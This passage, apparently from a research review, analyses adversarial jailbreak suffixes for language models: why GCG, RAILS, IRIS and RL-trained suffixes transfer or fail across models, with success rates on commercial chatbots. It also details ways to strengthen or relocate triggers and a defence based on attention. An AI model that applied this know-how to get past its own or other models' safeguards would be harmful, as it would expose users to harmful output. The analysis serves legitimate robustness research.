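Other large collections of suffixes also vary widely in strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes 100 GCG suffixes made for different requests. One stood out because it worked on a wide range of requests to the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers had trouble finding suffixes that also worked on other models, so they limited their analysis to Qwen. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes from Gemma2-2B on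 741 harmful instructions to the same model. Most worked on at least 2% of the instructions, but their success rates varied widely. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and also found that some worked on many more requests than others.

Some of this variation is due to chance. When Huang and colleagues repeated GCG with ten different random starting points, the suffixes differed considerably in how many requests they worked on. The request used in the search also mattered. Over ten runs, the five best requests produced significantly stronger suffixes than the five worst. An attacker could therefore improve the odds of finding a strong suffix by running many short searches instead of one long one.

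The attacker still has to find the suffix that works best on the target model. Trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests takes 2,500 responses from the target model, and someone has to score them. An attacker with less access could pick the suffix that works best on an open model, but a different one might work better on the target.

Results on commercial models also depend on the source model. When Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 as the source and tested on 50 new requests, ordinary GCG succeeded on 20% of them with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2% with GPT-4o and 0% with GPT-4. IRIS, a search objective that also suppresses the model's internal signs of refusal, had much higher success rates. On the HarmBench collection, a single IRIS suffix succeeded on 43% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini, and trying 50 suffixes per request raised this to 71%.

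Transfer rates should also be compared with how often a model answers the same requests without a suffix. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded 9.0% of the time on Llama-2, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4, and takes this as evidence that the models share weaknesses. But some of the difference could come from requests that the GPT models would have answered without a suffix. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered 8.0% of requests that had no suffix.

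A fair comparison of search methods gives each method the same number of runs, uses the same rule to choose a trigger, and tests the chosen trigger on new requests. Otherwise, a method judged by its best trigger out of 50 will look better than one judged by the average of three, even if both produce equally good triggers.

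## Why a trigger fits the model and objective it was found on

If a trigger works on Vicuna and fails on Llama 2, it must depend on something the two models don't share. Quirks of a training dataset explain some early classifier triggers, but not gibberish that jailbreaks one chat model but not another. Researchers have blamed the gradient, the way each model splits text into tokens, searches that run too long, objectives that aim for one fixed reply, and the internal processes a trigger disrupts. The evidence for these explanations ranges from controlled experiments to a comparison of two averages.

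### Whether the gradient is to blame

A gradient depends on a model's exact weights, and two models that give similar answers can have very different gradients. A search guided by one model's gradients might pick tokens that exploit details specific to that model. If so, triggers found without gradients should fit their source model less closely.

RAILS, a random-swap search by Nurlanov and colleagues, allows a direct comparison with GCG. It tries about a thousand swaps per round and continues from the best one. For the comparison, they reduced RAILS to this basic loop and gave both methods 20-token suffixes, a separate suffix for each request and a limit of 250,000 loss evaluations. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, basic RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). The difference is too small to show that either method is better, which fits Hofer and colleagues' finding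 that random proposals did at least as well as GCG's in attacks on agents.

The two rates show that a search can fit a model about as well without its gradients. Because both rates measure success on the source model, they leave open which method's triggers transfer better. The similar fit makes sense, since GCG and RAILS both use the true loss to make their final choice. Both also search locally, changing one token at a time and settling on one low-loss suffix among many. If the suffixes they can reach mostly exploit the source model's quirks, either method will probably return one that does.

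### One string, different tokens

A search picks tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the target model's tokenizer splits by its own rules. For example, a search on Model A might pick the tokens "glim" and "porting". If the attacker sends "glimporting" to Model B, whose vocabulary contains neither token, its tokenizer might split the string into "gl", "import" and "ing". Model B would then receive three embeddings instead of two, including one for a common word that the search never tested.

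Nurlanov and colleagues compared the vocabularies of six tokenizers. For each ordered pair, they computed the share of the first vocabulary that also appears in the second, $|V_i\cap V_j|/|V_i|$. The mean was 49.0%, but the share depends heavily on which vocabulary comes first. Gemini Pro's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and includes 85% of Llama 2's 32,000, while Llama 2's includes only 9% of Gemini Pro's.

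Triggers survive a change of tokenizer better than these figures suggest. Nurlanov and colleagues split RAILS suffixes with each tokenizer in turn and measured token consistency, the share of tokens from one tokenizer that also came out of another. It averaged 81.1% for suffixes found on a single model and 84.0% for suffixes found on several models at once. The number of tokens also changed, with Llama 2's tokenizer splitting the single-model suffixes into 20.2 tokens on average and that of Baichuan2, another open model, splitting them into 27.0.

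Nurlanov and colleagues take the higher consistency as a sign that a search on several models finds patterns that survive a change of tokenizer, which they link to better transfer. But the difference is only three points, and most of it comes from Baichuan2, which wasn't a target in their transfer tests. Without the pairs that include Baichuan2, the averages are about 88% and 89%. Suffixes found on several models may also transfer better because they had to work with more than one set of weights, regardless of how they are tokenized. A direct test would restrict a single-model search to tokens that the target's tokenizer leaves intact, then check whether transfer improves.

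Triggers also fail to transfer between models that split text identically. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat share a tokenizer, yet Meade and colleagues couldn't transfer triggers from one to the other, though some of those triggers were already weak. Vicuna-7B uses the same tokenizer because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 100 harmful requests. The suffixes worked for 91% of the requests on Vicuna and for none of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Differences in tokenization can't explain these failures, though they may well weaken triggers in other cases.

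### Searching for too long

A search may first find changes that work broadly, then make adjustments that help only on the requests and models it is scored on. In the 2023 GCG run on four models, success on other models began to fall in the second half of the search, which is consistent with this pattern.

*AnchorRep* found that suffixes with a higher final loss, meaning they had come less close to their own goal, worked better on other requests. The researchers took 15 suffixes that GCG had made for single requests on five source models, and tried each on 29 other requests to Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. *AnchorRep* hypothesizes that a long search fits a suffix to the wording of its own request, while a less finished suffix keeps a broader effect.

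This result is a correlation, and it must rest on very few high-loss suffixes. The success rate over all 15 suffixes was 51.3%, which fits a split of three high-loss and twelve low-loss. One of the three worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and without it the high-loss group's success rate would be about 60%. The suffixes also came from different models and requests, and a loss of 2 may not mean the same thing on each model.

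*AnchorRep* also contains a better-controlled test, in which longer searches did not make suffixes less likely to work on other requests. The researchers ran GCG on Mistral-7B for ten requests, stopped it after 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps, and tried the suffixes on eight other requests. From 10 steps to 500, the mean loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, and the success rate rose from 30.0% to 36.2%. With 80 combinations of suffix and request at each length, that rise is only five successes and could easily be chance. Some of the 30% may also come from requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix. On Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, suffixes worked on new requests less than 1% of the time.

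The two findings about longer searches can both be right, because the 2023 run measured success on other models, while *AnchorRep* stopped its searches early to test other requests to the same model. Extra steps could reduce transfer to other models without affecting transfer to other requests.

Longer suffixes seem to overfit as well. When Nurlanov and colleagues varied the length, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of losses, because they deliberately changed the length. They suggest that longer strings fit the source model's attention patterns or its tokenizer, but the experiment doesn't show which.

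### Aiming for one opening

GCG's loss adds up the losses on each token of its target phrase:

$$L(t)=-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(y_k\mid x,t,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Each term assumes that the model has already produced the earlier tokens of the phrase. After "Sure, here", most models will readily continue with "is", even if they would never have started with "Sure". The first token is harder because a refusal would begin there. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss at several positions during GCG runs and concluded that the first token was the main obstacle.

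Giving every token equal weight can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens. The first has a probability of 1%, and each of the other nine has a probability of 50% given the tokens before it. One swap raises the first token's probability to 3%, which lowers the loss by 1.1. Another swap raises each of the other nine to 60%, which lowers the loss by 1.6. GCG would choose the second swap, although the model would still begin with a different token 99% of the time.

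Liu and colleagues therefore developed DeGCG, which splits the search into two stages. The first stage looks for a suffix that makes the model start with a word such as "Sure", whatever the request. The second continues from that suffix and aims for the full phrase. With the same total of 500 steps, this doubled the success rate on new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.5% to 39.0%.

They also ran the two stages on different models. When the initial suffix came from Starling, Mistral or OpenChat, the success rate on Llama 2 was between 25% and 30%, still higher than with plain GCG. The results were less consistent on models that are easier to attack. With Mistral as the target, plain GCG scored 84.4%, and three of the four starting suffixes brought no improvement. The second stage adjusts the suffix to the target model, so this isn't transfer in the usual sense. Still, it suggests that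 a suffix that gets one model to say "Sure" is a useful starting point on another, even if it wouldn't work there unchanged.

DeGCG shows that the form of the loss affects how well a search does, but it doesn't show that targeting a fixed phrase makes triggers fail on other models. It plausibly might, because models comply in different words. In one example from Nurlanov and colleagues, the same suffix led GPT-3.5 to begin with "Sure", GPT-4 to begin with a title and comply, and Llama 2 to begin with "Sure" and then refuse. Beginning with "Sure" was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. A search for an exact phrase may be optimising for something that only some models produce, much as an attack on a classifier can go wrong by targeting one written form of a label.

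The full version of RAILS relies less on the opening. It saves every suffix it tests, then picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different points in the search. It then uses a judge model to check the source model's full responses and identify which suffixes worked. Together with a stricter form of the loss, this raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to 78%, still with one suffix per request. Without the stricter loss, the rate was still 77%. Having 100 candidates must account for part of the gain, but the result also shows that the suffix with the lowest loss is often not the best one, even on the source model.

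Other recent work changes the objective. Cakar and colleagues guide their search by the model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, also uses internal signs of refusal, and its suffixes transferred better than those from ordinary GCG.

### How far a suffix moves a model away from refusing

Inside a model, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the refusal direction at a given layer, researchers average the activations at the last token over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

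$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that subtracting one particular direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and that adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study which suffixes carry over to new requests. Let $a$ be the activations at the end of a plain request and $a'$ the activations at the end of the same request with a suffix. They computed three quantities:

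- Refusal connectivity, $a\cdot v$, measures how strongly the plain request points towards refusal.
- Suffix push, $a\cdot v-a'\cdot v$, measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

For example, in two dimensions with $v=(1,0)$, $a=(3,1)$ and $a'=(1,2.5)$, the connectivity is 3, the push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.5.

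They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. For each language model, they then fitted a statistical model to the 990,000 results to predict success from the three quantities, allowing for some requests and suffixes doing better than others overall. Each figure in the table is the change in the log odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

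| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own connectivity mattered more. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift had a less consistent effect. Analyzed alone, it was associated with more success on all four models, but its effect turned negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 once the analysis included the other two quantities.

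Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would work on both. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the three activation measures and their interactions explained between 19% and 69%. So a suffix isn't tied to a request mainly by the request's topic.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as more aligned than Qwen, so a source model that is harder to attack may produce stronger suffixes. But suffixes also carried over to new requests most often on Qwen, so Qwen may just be easier to attack, which would produce the same imbalance even if the source model made no difference. Suffix push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to find any pattern.

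Most of this evidence is correlational. Ball and colleagues measured activations just before the response, when those activations may already largely determine whether the model will refuse. A large push could therefore describe a successful jailbreak more than it explains why one suffix succeeds so widely.

Two further experiments come closer to testing causation. In one, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push. At the best of six settings, the share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, though at two other settings it fell to about 1%. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the share from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from 29 to 53 successes out of 2,000. They identified the best settings from these same results, so luck may account for some of the gain, and more than 97% of pairs still failed. In the other experiment, they reworded requests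 to change their refusal connectivity. Attacks succeeded less often on requests with higher connectivity, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

*AnchorRep* proposes a different internal explanation, that triggers transfer between models that represent harmful prompts in similar ways. It measured similarity by whether prompts that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. Within a family, such as Llama or Mistral, triggers transferred more between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so similarity can't explain transfer in general.

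The researchers then trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, and the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral fell from 36% to about 1%. But the training also pushed activations towards refusal. When they left out the part of the training that made the two models differ, the success rate still fell to zero, though the models refused many more harmless requests. The drop is therefore weak evidence that similar representations had caused the transfer.

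### How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

The best causal evidence comes from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, the study of 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, though it covers transfer to new requests, not new models. It is about attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat model, a few template markers separate the user's text from the response.

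The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking it to the template markers made almost every jailbreak fail, while blocking it to the opening words of the response only sometimes did. They then wrote the agreeable opening into the response and blocked attention to the markers again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix must do more than get the model to say "Sure".

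They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request and copying the attention output at the template markers from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So in Gemma 2, the flow of information from the suffix to the markers is necessary for nearly all of these jailbreaks and sufficient for most of them.

To measure how far a suffix dominates this flow, the researchers compared its contribution $c$ to the attention output at the last marker with the total output $y$ from all tokens:

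$$D=\frac{c\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The tokens' scores add up to 1. If all the contributions sum to $(2,0)$ and the suffix contributes $(1.5,1)$, the suffix's score is 0.75. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. In some layers, the request's contribution almost disappeared. Among 350 suffixes, those with higher scores in one of the later layers tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

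Two interventions tested whether this link is causal. The first added a reward to GCG's loss for attention from the suffix to the markers, and its effect was measured by how many requests the average suffix worked on. The second, a defence, cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the markers to a tenth of their size. It was tested on a set of prompts on which about 60% of attacks had succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent, before and after each change.

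| Model | Reward for attention | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2 → 20.9 | 60.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 → 38.6 | 60.0 → 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 → 9.5 | 60.0 → 23.7 |

The defence lowered scores on two tests of general ability by no more than about two points. The reward clearly helped on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but the gain on Qwen was within the margin of error. So stronger attention to the markers makes a suffix work on more requests on at least two models.

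If suffixes work through the template markers, they might well fail on a model with a different template. That would help explain why suffixes found on Vicuna fail on Llama 2, which has the same tokenizer but a different template. This is a guess, because all of these tests used the suffixes only on the model they were found on.

The account may also apply only to suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues used GCG to find prefixes, which go before the request, and examined attention during successful attacks on Llama 2. At most layers, the model attended more to the request than to the prefix. They measured attention from the words of the response rather than from the template markers, so this doesn't directly contradict the results on Gemma 2.

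### Moving or editing a trigger

Eddoubi and colleagues also studied brittleness in its other sense, sensitivity to small changes. They found triggers as prefixes and as suffixes on five models, then tried each trigger both before and after the request. They counted a request as a success if the trigger worked in either position. The results therefore show how many successes the second position adds, but not how many are lost when a trigger is moved.

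On the source model, the second position usually added little. It added nothing to the 94% success rate that suffixes achieved on Mistral, though it raised the success rate of prefixes on Vicuna from 83% to 99%.

Position mattered far more when triggers from other models were used on Vicuna. The table's last column gives the share of requests on which a suffix failed at the end but worked at the front.

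| Source model | Prefix, at the front (%) | Suffix, at the end (%) | Suffix, only at the front (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 53 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen | 48 | 15 | 37 |
| Mistral | 52 | 19 | 44 |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 24 | 49 |

With all four source models, the suffixes worked on more requests when placed before the request, where the search had never tried them, than after it. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar in 2019, when removing tokens from a trigger improved it on another model. An attack that looks weak in one position can therefore be much stronger in another. But the success rates for suffixes placed before the request are so similar that Vicuna may be vulnerable to gibberish in that position, whatever search produced it. Testing random tokens before the same requests would show whether it is. Llama 2 resisted triggers from the other four models in both positions, with success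 rates of 0% or 1%.

Tokenisation may explain why edits to single characters, the basis of Robey and colleagues' defence, can do so much damage to a trigger. If someone changes "glimporting" to "glinporting", Model A can no longer use the token "glim" and may split that part of the string into two or three other tokens. A typo in a readable instruction also changes the tokens, but it usually leaves enough meaning for the model to follow the instruction, whereas gibberish has no such meaning to preserve. If this explanation is right, character edits should damage any gibberish trigger, including one found without gradients.

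### Which causes belong to gradient search

Only one of these limits clearly comes from using gradients. GCG's source models have to share a tokenizer, so they are often closely related. RAILS has no such limit, so Nurlanov and colleagues could vary the source models freely. They tested the resulting suffixes on three commercial models, trying up to 20 per request and counting a success if any of them worked. The table shows success rates in percent.

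| Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 | 51.2 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 78.0 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

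The single-model rows show that a search without gradients can also produce triggers that work mainly on the model they were found on. RAILS succeeded on every request to Vicuna, but the suffixes it found there worked on only 4.9% of requests to Gemini Pro, even with up to 20 tries.

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that searching across different tokenizers is the key to transfer, but their results don't isolate that factor. Adding Qwen to Llama 2 helped more than adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, but Qwen was also a better source than Vicuna when each was used alone, at least for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. In the set of three models, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%, but lowered it by 22 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 10 on Gemini Pro. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 requests, so the improvement on GPT-4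 amounts to four requests.

The other proposed causes would affect any search that scores its candidates on one model. A search that uses random swaps, evolution or reinforcement learning could overfit to a fixed opening, run for too long, or return a string that other models split into different tokens. Changing a gradient search can reduce some of these problems. The reward for attention more than quadrupled the average reach of GCG's suffixes on Llama 3.1, and GCG still used gradients to choose which tokens to test.

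## A suffix learned by reinforcement learning, and what its results show

A search can fit one model about equally well with or without gradients, so dropping the gradient is unlikely to improve transfer by itself. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* gives a different reason to expect better results, arguing that gradient searches rely on local information and leave most possible suffixes untried, while a program that samples suffixes and learns from their scores can explore more widely.

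Soor and colleagues wrote that paper in December 2025, the same month as their Gumbel-Softmax paper, which uses gradients to optimize nearly the same objective on the same tasks and models. Comparing the two gives some idea of whether the objective or the search method matters more.

### Sampling suffixes from a policy

The reinforcement-learning method leaves the source model unchanged and trains a policy, which is a probability distribution over suffixes. The policy has a separate distribution over the vocabulary for each of the suffix's $K$ positions, so the probability of a suffix $t$ is

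$$\pi(t)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(t_i)$$

With four positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2's, the policy consists of 600,000 adjustable scores. At first, the program samples widely. As it learns, it raises the scores of tokens from suffixes that did well, so it samples those tokens more often.

Each of the 200 rounds has the same steps:

1. Draw 32 examples from a mixture of five tasks, and sample suffixes from the policy.
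2. Put a suffix after each prompt and before the words "The answer is:", and get the model's probabilities for the correct label.
3. Turn those probabilities into a reward, which is higher when the correct label is less likely.
4. Adjust the policy to favour suffixes that earned more than usual.

The program needs the model's probabilities for label words, but not its weights or gradients. The "policy gradient" in step 4 is the slope with respect to the policy's own scores, so the program can compute it without access to the model's weights or gradients.

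The policy chooses each token independently, so it cannot represent that a token works only next to a particular neighbour. Suppose the two-token suffixes AB and CD both work, but AD and CB don't. A policy that gives A and C equal probability in the first position, and B and D equal probability in the second, will produce AD or CB half the time. To do better, it has to settle on one of the two working suffixes, much as a greedy search does.

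It is also doubtful that the method explores more than a gradient search does. If the program drew a new suffix for every example, it would try 6,400 suffixes in 200 rounds. GCG tested about 256,000 in its original chat-model experiments, although it stayed close to its current suffix and did not sample from the whole vocabulary.

### Calibrated cross-entropy

The reward corrects for label bias, a model's tendency to prefer one answer whatever the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias in GPT-3 by showing it one negative and one positive review with their labels, then asking it to classify the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for this, the paper divided each label's probability for a real input by its probability for content-free text such as "N/A", then chose the label with the highest result.

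Calibrated cross-entropy, or CalCE, uses a similar comparison to score an attack. Let $p(s\mid x,t)$ be the probability of a label surface $s$ given the input $x$ and suffix $t$. Let $p_0(s)$ be its probability when the model sees only "The answer is:", with no input or suffix. Then

$$\text{CalCE}(s)=-\log p(s\mid x,t)+\log p_0(s)=-\log\frac{p(s\mid x,t)}{p_0(s)}$$

If "yes" is correct and has a probability of 0.5 with the input and 0.25 without it, its CalCE is $-\ln 2$, or about −0.69. A negative value means that the input makes the correct answer more likely, so an attacker tries to raise the value. The reinforcement-learning paper at one point describes a lower CalCE as weaker confidence in the correct label, the reverse of what its formula implies, but it still counts an increase in CalCE as a success for the attack.

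### Adding up the surfaces

A label's surfaces compete with one another for probability. As Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out, a model that splits its probability between "computer" and "PC" may rank a wrong answer above both. They proposed weighting each answer by how likely it was to begin with. The reinforcement-learning paper combines the two ideas by adding up the calibrated scores of all the surfaces $S(y)$ of the correct label:

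$$R=-\log\sum_{s\in S(y)}\exp(-\text{CalCE}(s))=-\log\sum_{s\in S(y)}\frac{p(s\mid x,t)}{p_0(s)}$$

In an invented example, the correct label has two surface forms, "yes" and "Yes". The probability of "yes" is 0.5 with the input and 0.25 without it, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.4 with the input and 0.2 without it. One suffix cuts only the probability of "yes", to 0.1. Another does the same and also cuts the probability of "Yes" to 0.08.

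| Suffix | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "Yes" | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 4 | −ln 4 = −1.39 |
| Cuts "yes" | 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | −ln 2.4 = −0.88 |
| Cuts both | 0.4 | 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 | −ln 0.8 = +0.22 |

Even a suffix that made "yes" impossible would score only $-\ln 2$, or −0.69, if it left the probability of "Yes" unchanged. To score better, it has to lower the probability of both spellings. This makes it harder for the search to improve its score by moving probability between spellings of the same word.

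### What the calibration does not do

The reinforcement-learning paper claims that, because of the calibration, a suffix has to change the model's decision in a meaningful way. But $p_0(s)$ doesn't depend on the suffix. If the label has only one surface, the reward is

$$R=-\log p(s\mid x,t)+\log p_0(s)$$

and the second term is the same for every suffix. The calibrated reward then ranks suffixes in exactly the same order as the ordinary loss.

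When a label has several surfaces, calibration only changes their weights. Each surface is weighted by $1/p_0(s)$, so those that are rare without an input count for more. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.5 with the input and 0.25 without it, while "yes." has 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios are 2 and 10, and the reward is $-\ln 12$, or −2.48. A suffix that cuts "yes." to 0.001 raises the reward to −1.10, although the label's total probability falls only from 0.51 to 0.501. A suffix that halves the probability of "yes" raises the reward only to −2.40. The search would therefore select the first suffix, even though it barely affects the prediction, which adds up the surfaces' probabilities without these weights.

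The calibration also doesn't stop a suffix from succeeding just by creating a new bias. Suppose a suffix lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.1 with or without an input. Compared with the original value of 0.25, this gives a CalCE of $\ln 2.5$, or +0.92, and the suffix earns a high reward. If the comparison prompt also included the suffix, both probabilities would be 0.1 and CalCE would be zero, the value for an input that makes no difference. The calibration would then distinguish a new bias from a reversal of how the model interprets the input.

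The reward also differs from the attacker's aim because it depends only on the correct label's probability. In the two-surface example, the second suffix lowers the total probability of "yes" and "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.18. If "no" stays at 0.1 and the remaining probability goes to words that aren't labels, the model still predicts the correct answer, even though the reward has risen by 1.61. A suffix that raised "no" from 0.3 to 0.45 while leaving "yes" at 0.4 would flip the answer but not raise the reward.

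Some evidence suggests that this gap matters in practice. Without a suffix, TinyLlama classified 50% of film reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing, but its average CalCE was −5.18. That corresponds to the correct label being about 180 times as likely with the review as without it. The wrong label must also have become much more likely, or the model would have done better. Much of CalCE therefore seems to measure whether the prompt gets the model to use label words. A suffix could raise CalCE by making the model less likely to answer in the expected form.

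Other researchers have found that content-free text is an unreliable measure of label bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" biased it towards positive answers on sentiment tasks, and that a random English word worked better. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), putting "N/A" in both halves of a two-sentence task makes a model lean towards "entailment", perhaps because the two halves match. A bare "The answer is:" avoids that problem but gives the model no information about the task.

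### From the reward to a new policy

The full reward subtracts two penalties:

$$\hat{R}=R-\lambda\,\text{CE}_{\text{LM}}(t)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\parallel U)$$

The first is a fluency penalty, which grows as the source model assigns the suffix a lower probability. The second measures how far the policy is from $U$, the distribution that gives every token the same probability. It discourages the policy from settling on a few tokens too early. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this distance is $K\log V-H(\pi)$, where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The program also encourages variety by adding an entropy bonus when it updates the policy. The paper does not give the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

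Rewards vary a lot between tasks, so the program subtracts a moving average for the same task from each reward to get the advantage. On Qwen2-1.5B, the average CalCE without a suffix was −8.60 for sentiment and −3.40 for PIQA, a task about everyday physical reasoning. If those were the moving averages, a reward of −8.0 on sentiment would give an advantage of +0.6, and a reward of −3.6 on PIQA would give −0.2. Without this step, a suffix could look good merely because the program had tested it on PIQA.

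The update uses a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It tries to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(t)}A(t)\right]$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This raises the probability of suffixes with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, each with a probability of 50%, and the program draws token A and gets an advantage of +0.6. With the paper's learning rate of 0.05 and no other terms, a plain gradient step raises A's score by 0.015 and lowers the other token's by the same amount. A's probability becomes 50.75%.

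Standard PPO limits how much one update can gain from changing the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, so that a lucky sample doesn't distort the policy. The paper's formula omits this limit, but an optional penalty discourages moving far from the old policy.

### Tasks and models

The five tasks are sentiment classification (SST-2), inference (RTE), paraphrase detection (MRPC), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and physical reasoning (PIQA). Each has two possible answers. The source and target models are Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, all small by 2025 standards. Each model uses a different prompt format.

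Every training batch mixes examples from several of these tasks, and the test uses new examples of the same five tasks. The results can therefore show transfer to new inputs and models, but not to new tasks. The method produces a single suffix for several tasks, which is useful to an attacker, but the search optimised the suffix for all of them.

Text added to a review can change the review's sentiment, which is why *FlipJev* excludes a sentiment dataset from its totals. The reinforcement-learning paper doesn't print its suffixes or mention a ban on words that express an opinion, so some of the apparent errors on SST-2 could be reasonable readings of the altered review.

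### The comparison with gradient search

The paper compares its method with AutoPrompt and with Universal Triggers, the gradient search by Wallace and colleagues. It uses all three to attack Qwen2-1.5B with four-token suffixes. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the change in CalCE. A successful attack lowers accuracy and raises CalCE.

| Task | Universal Triggers | AutoPrompt | Reinforcement learning |
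|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −7 / +1.10 | −8 / +1.40 | −14 / +0.55 |
| RTE | −15 / +0.20 | −3 / +0.25 | −22 / +0.26 |
| MRPC | −21 / +0.10 | −4 / +0.25 | −46 / +0.47 |
| BoolQ | −8 / +0.60 | −1 / +0.80 | −11 / +0.23 |
| PIQA | −16 / +0.30 | −4 / +0.10 | −4 / +0.45 |
| Mean | −13.4 / +0.46 | −4.0 / +0.56 | −19.4 / +0.39 |

The learned suffix reduced accuracy the most on four of the five tasks. On PIQA, Universal Triggers reduced accuracy four times as much as the learned suffix did. Much of the learned suffix's overall lead comes from MRPC. Without that task, the learned suffix's mean reduction is 12.8 points, compared with 11.5 for Universal Triggers.

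The learned suffix has the lowest mean CalCE of the three, even though its method is designed to raise CalCE. Both older methods raised it more on SST-2 and BoolQ. The fluency penalty may have limited the learned suffix, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider exploration finds better solutions. The BoolQ figure is also uncertain, since the paper gives +0.23 in this comparison and +0.43 elsewhere for what appears to be the same test.

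All these tests used the source model, Qwen2-1.5B. They support the claim that reinforcement learning found a suffix that reduced accuracy on that model more than the others did, but they don't show whether it transfers better.

### Transfer to the other two models

The transfer experiment trained suffixes on each model in turn and tested them on all three. This table shows the results for four-token suffixes, in the same format.

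| Source → target | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA | Mean accuracy change |
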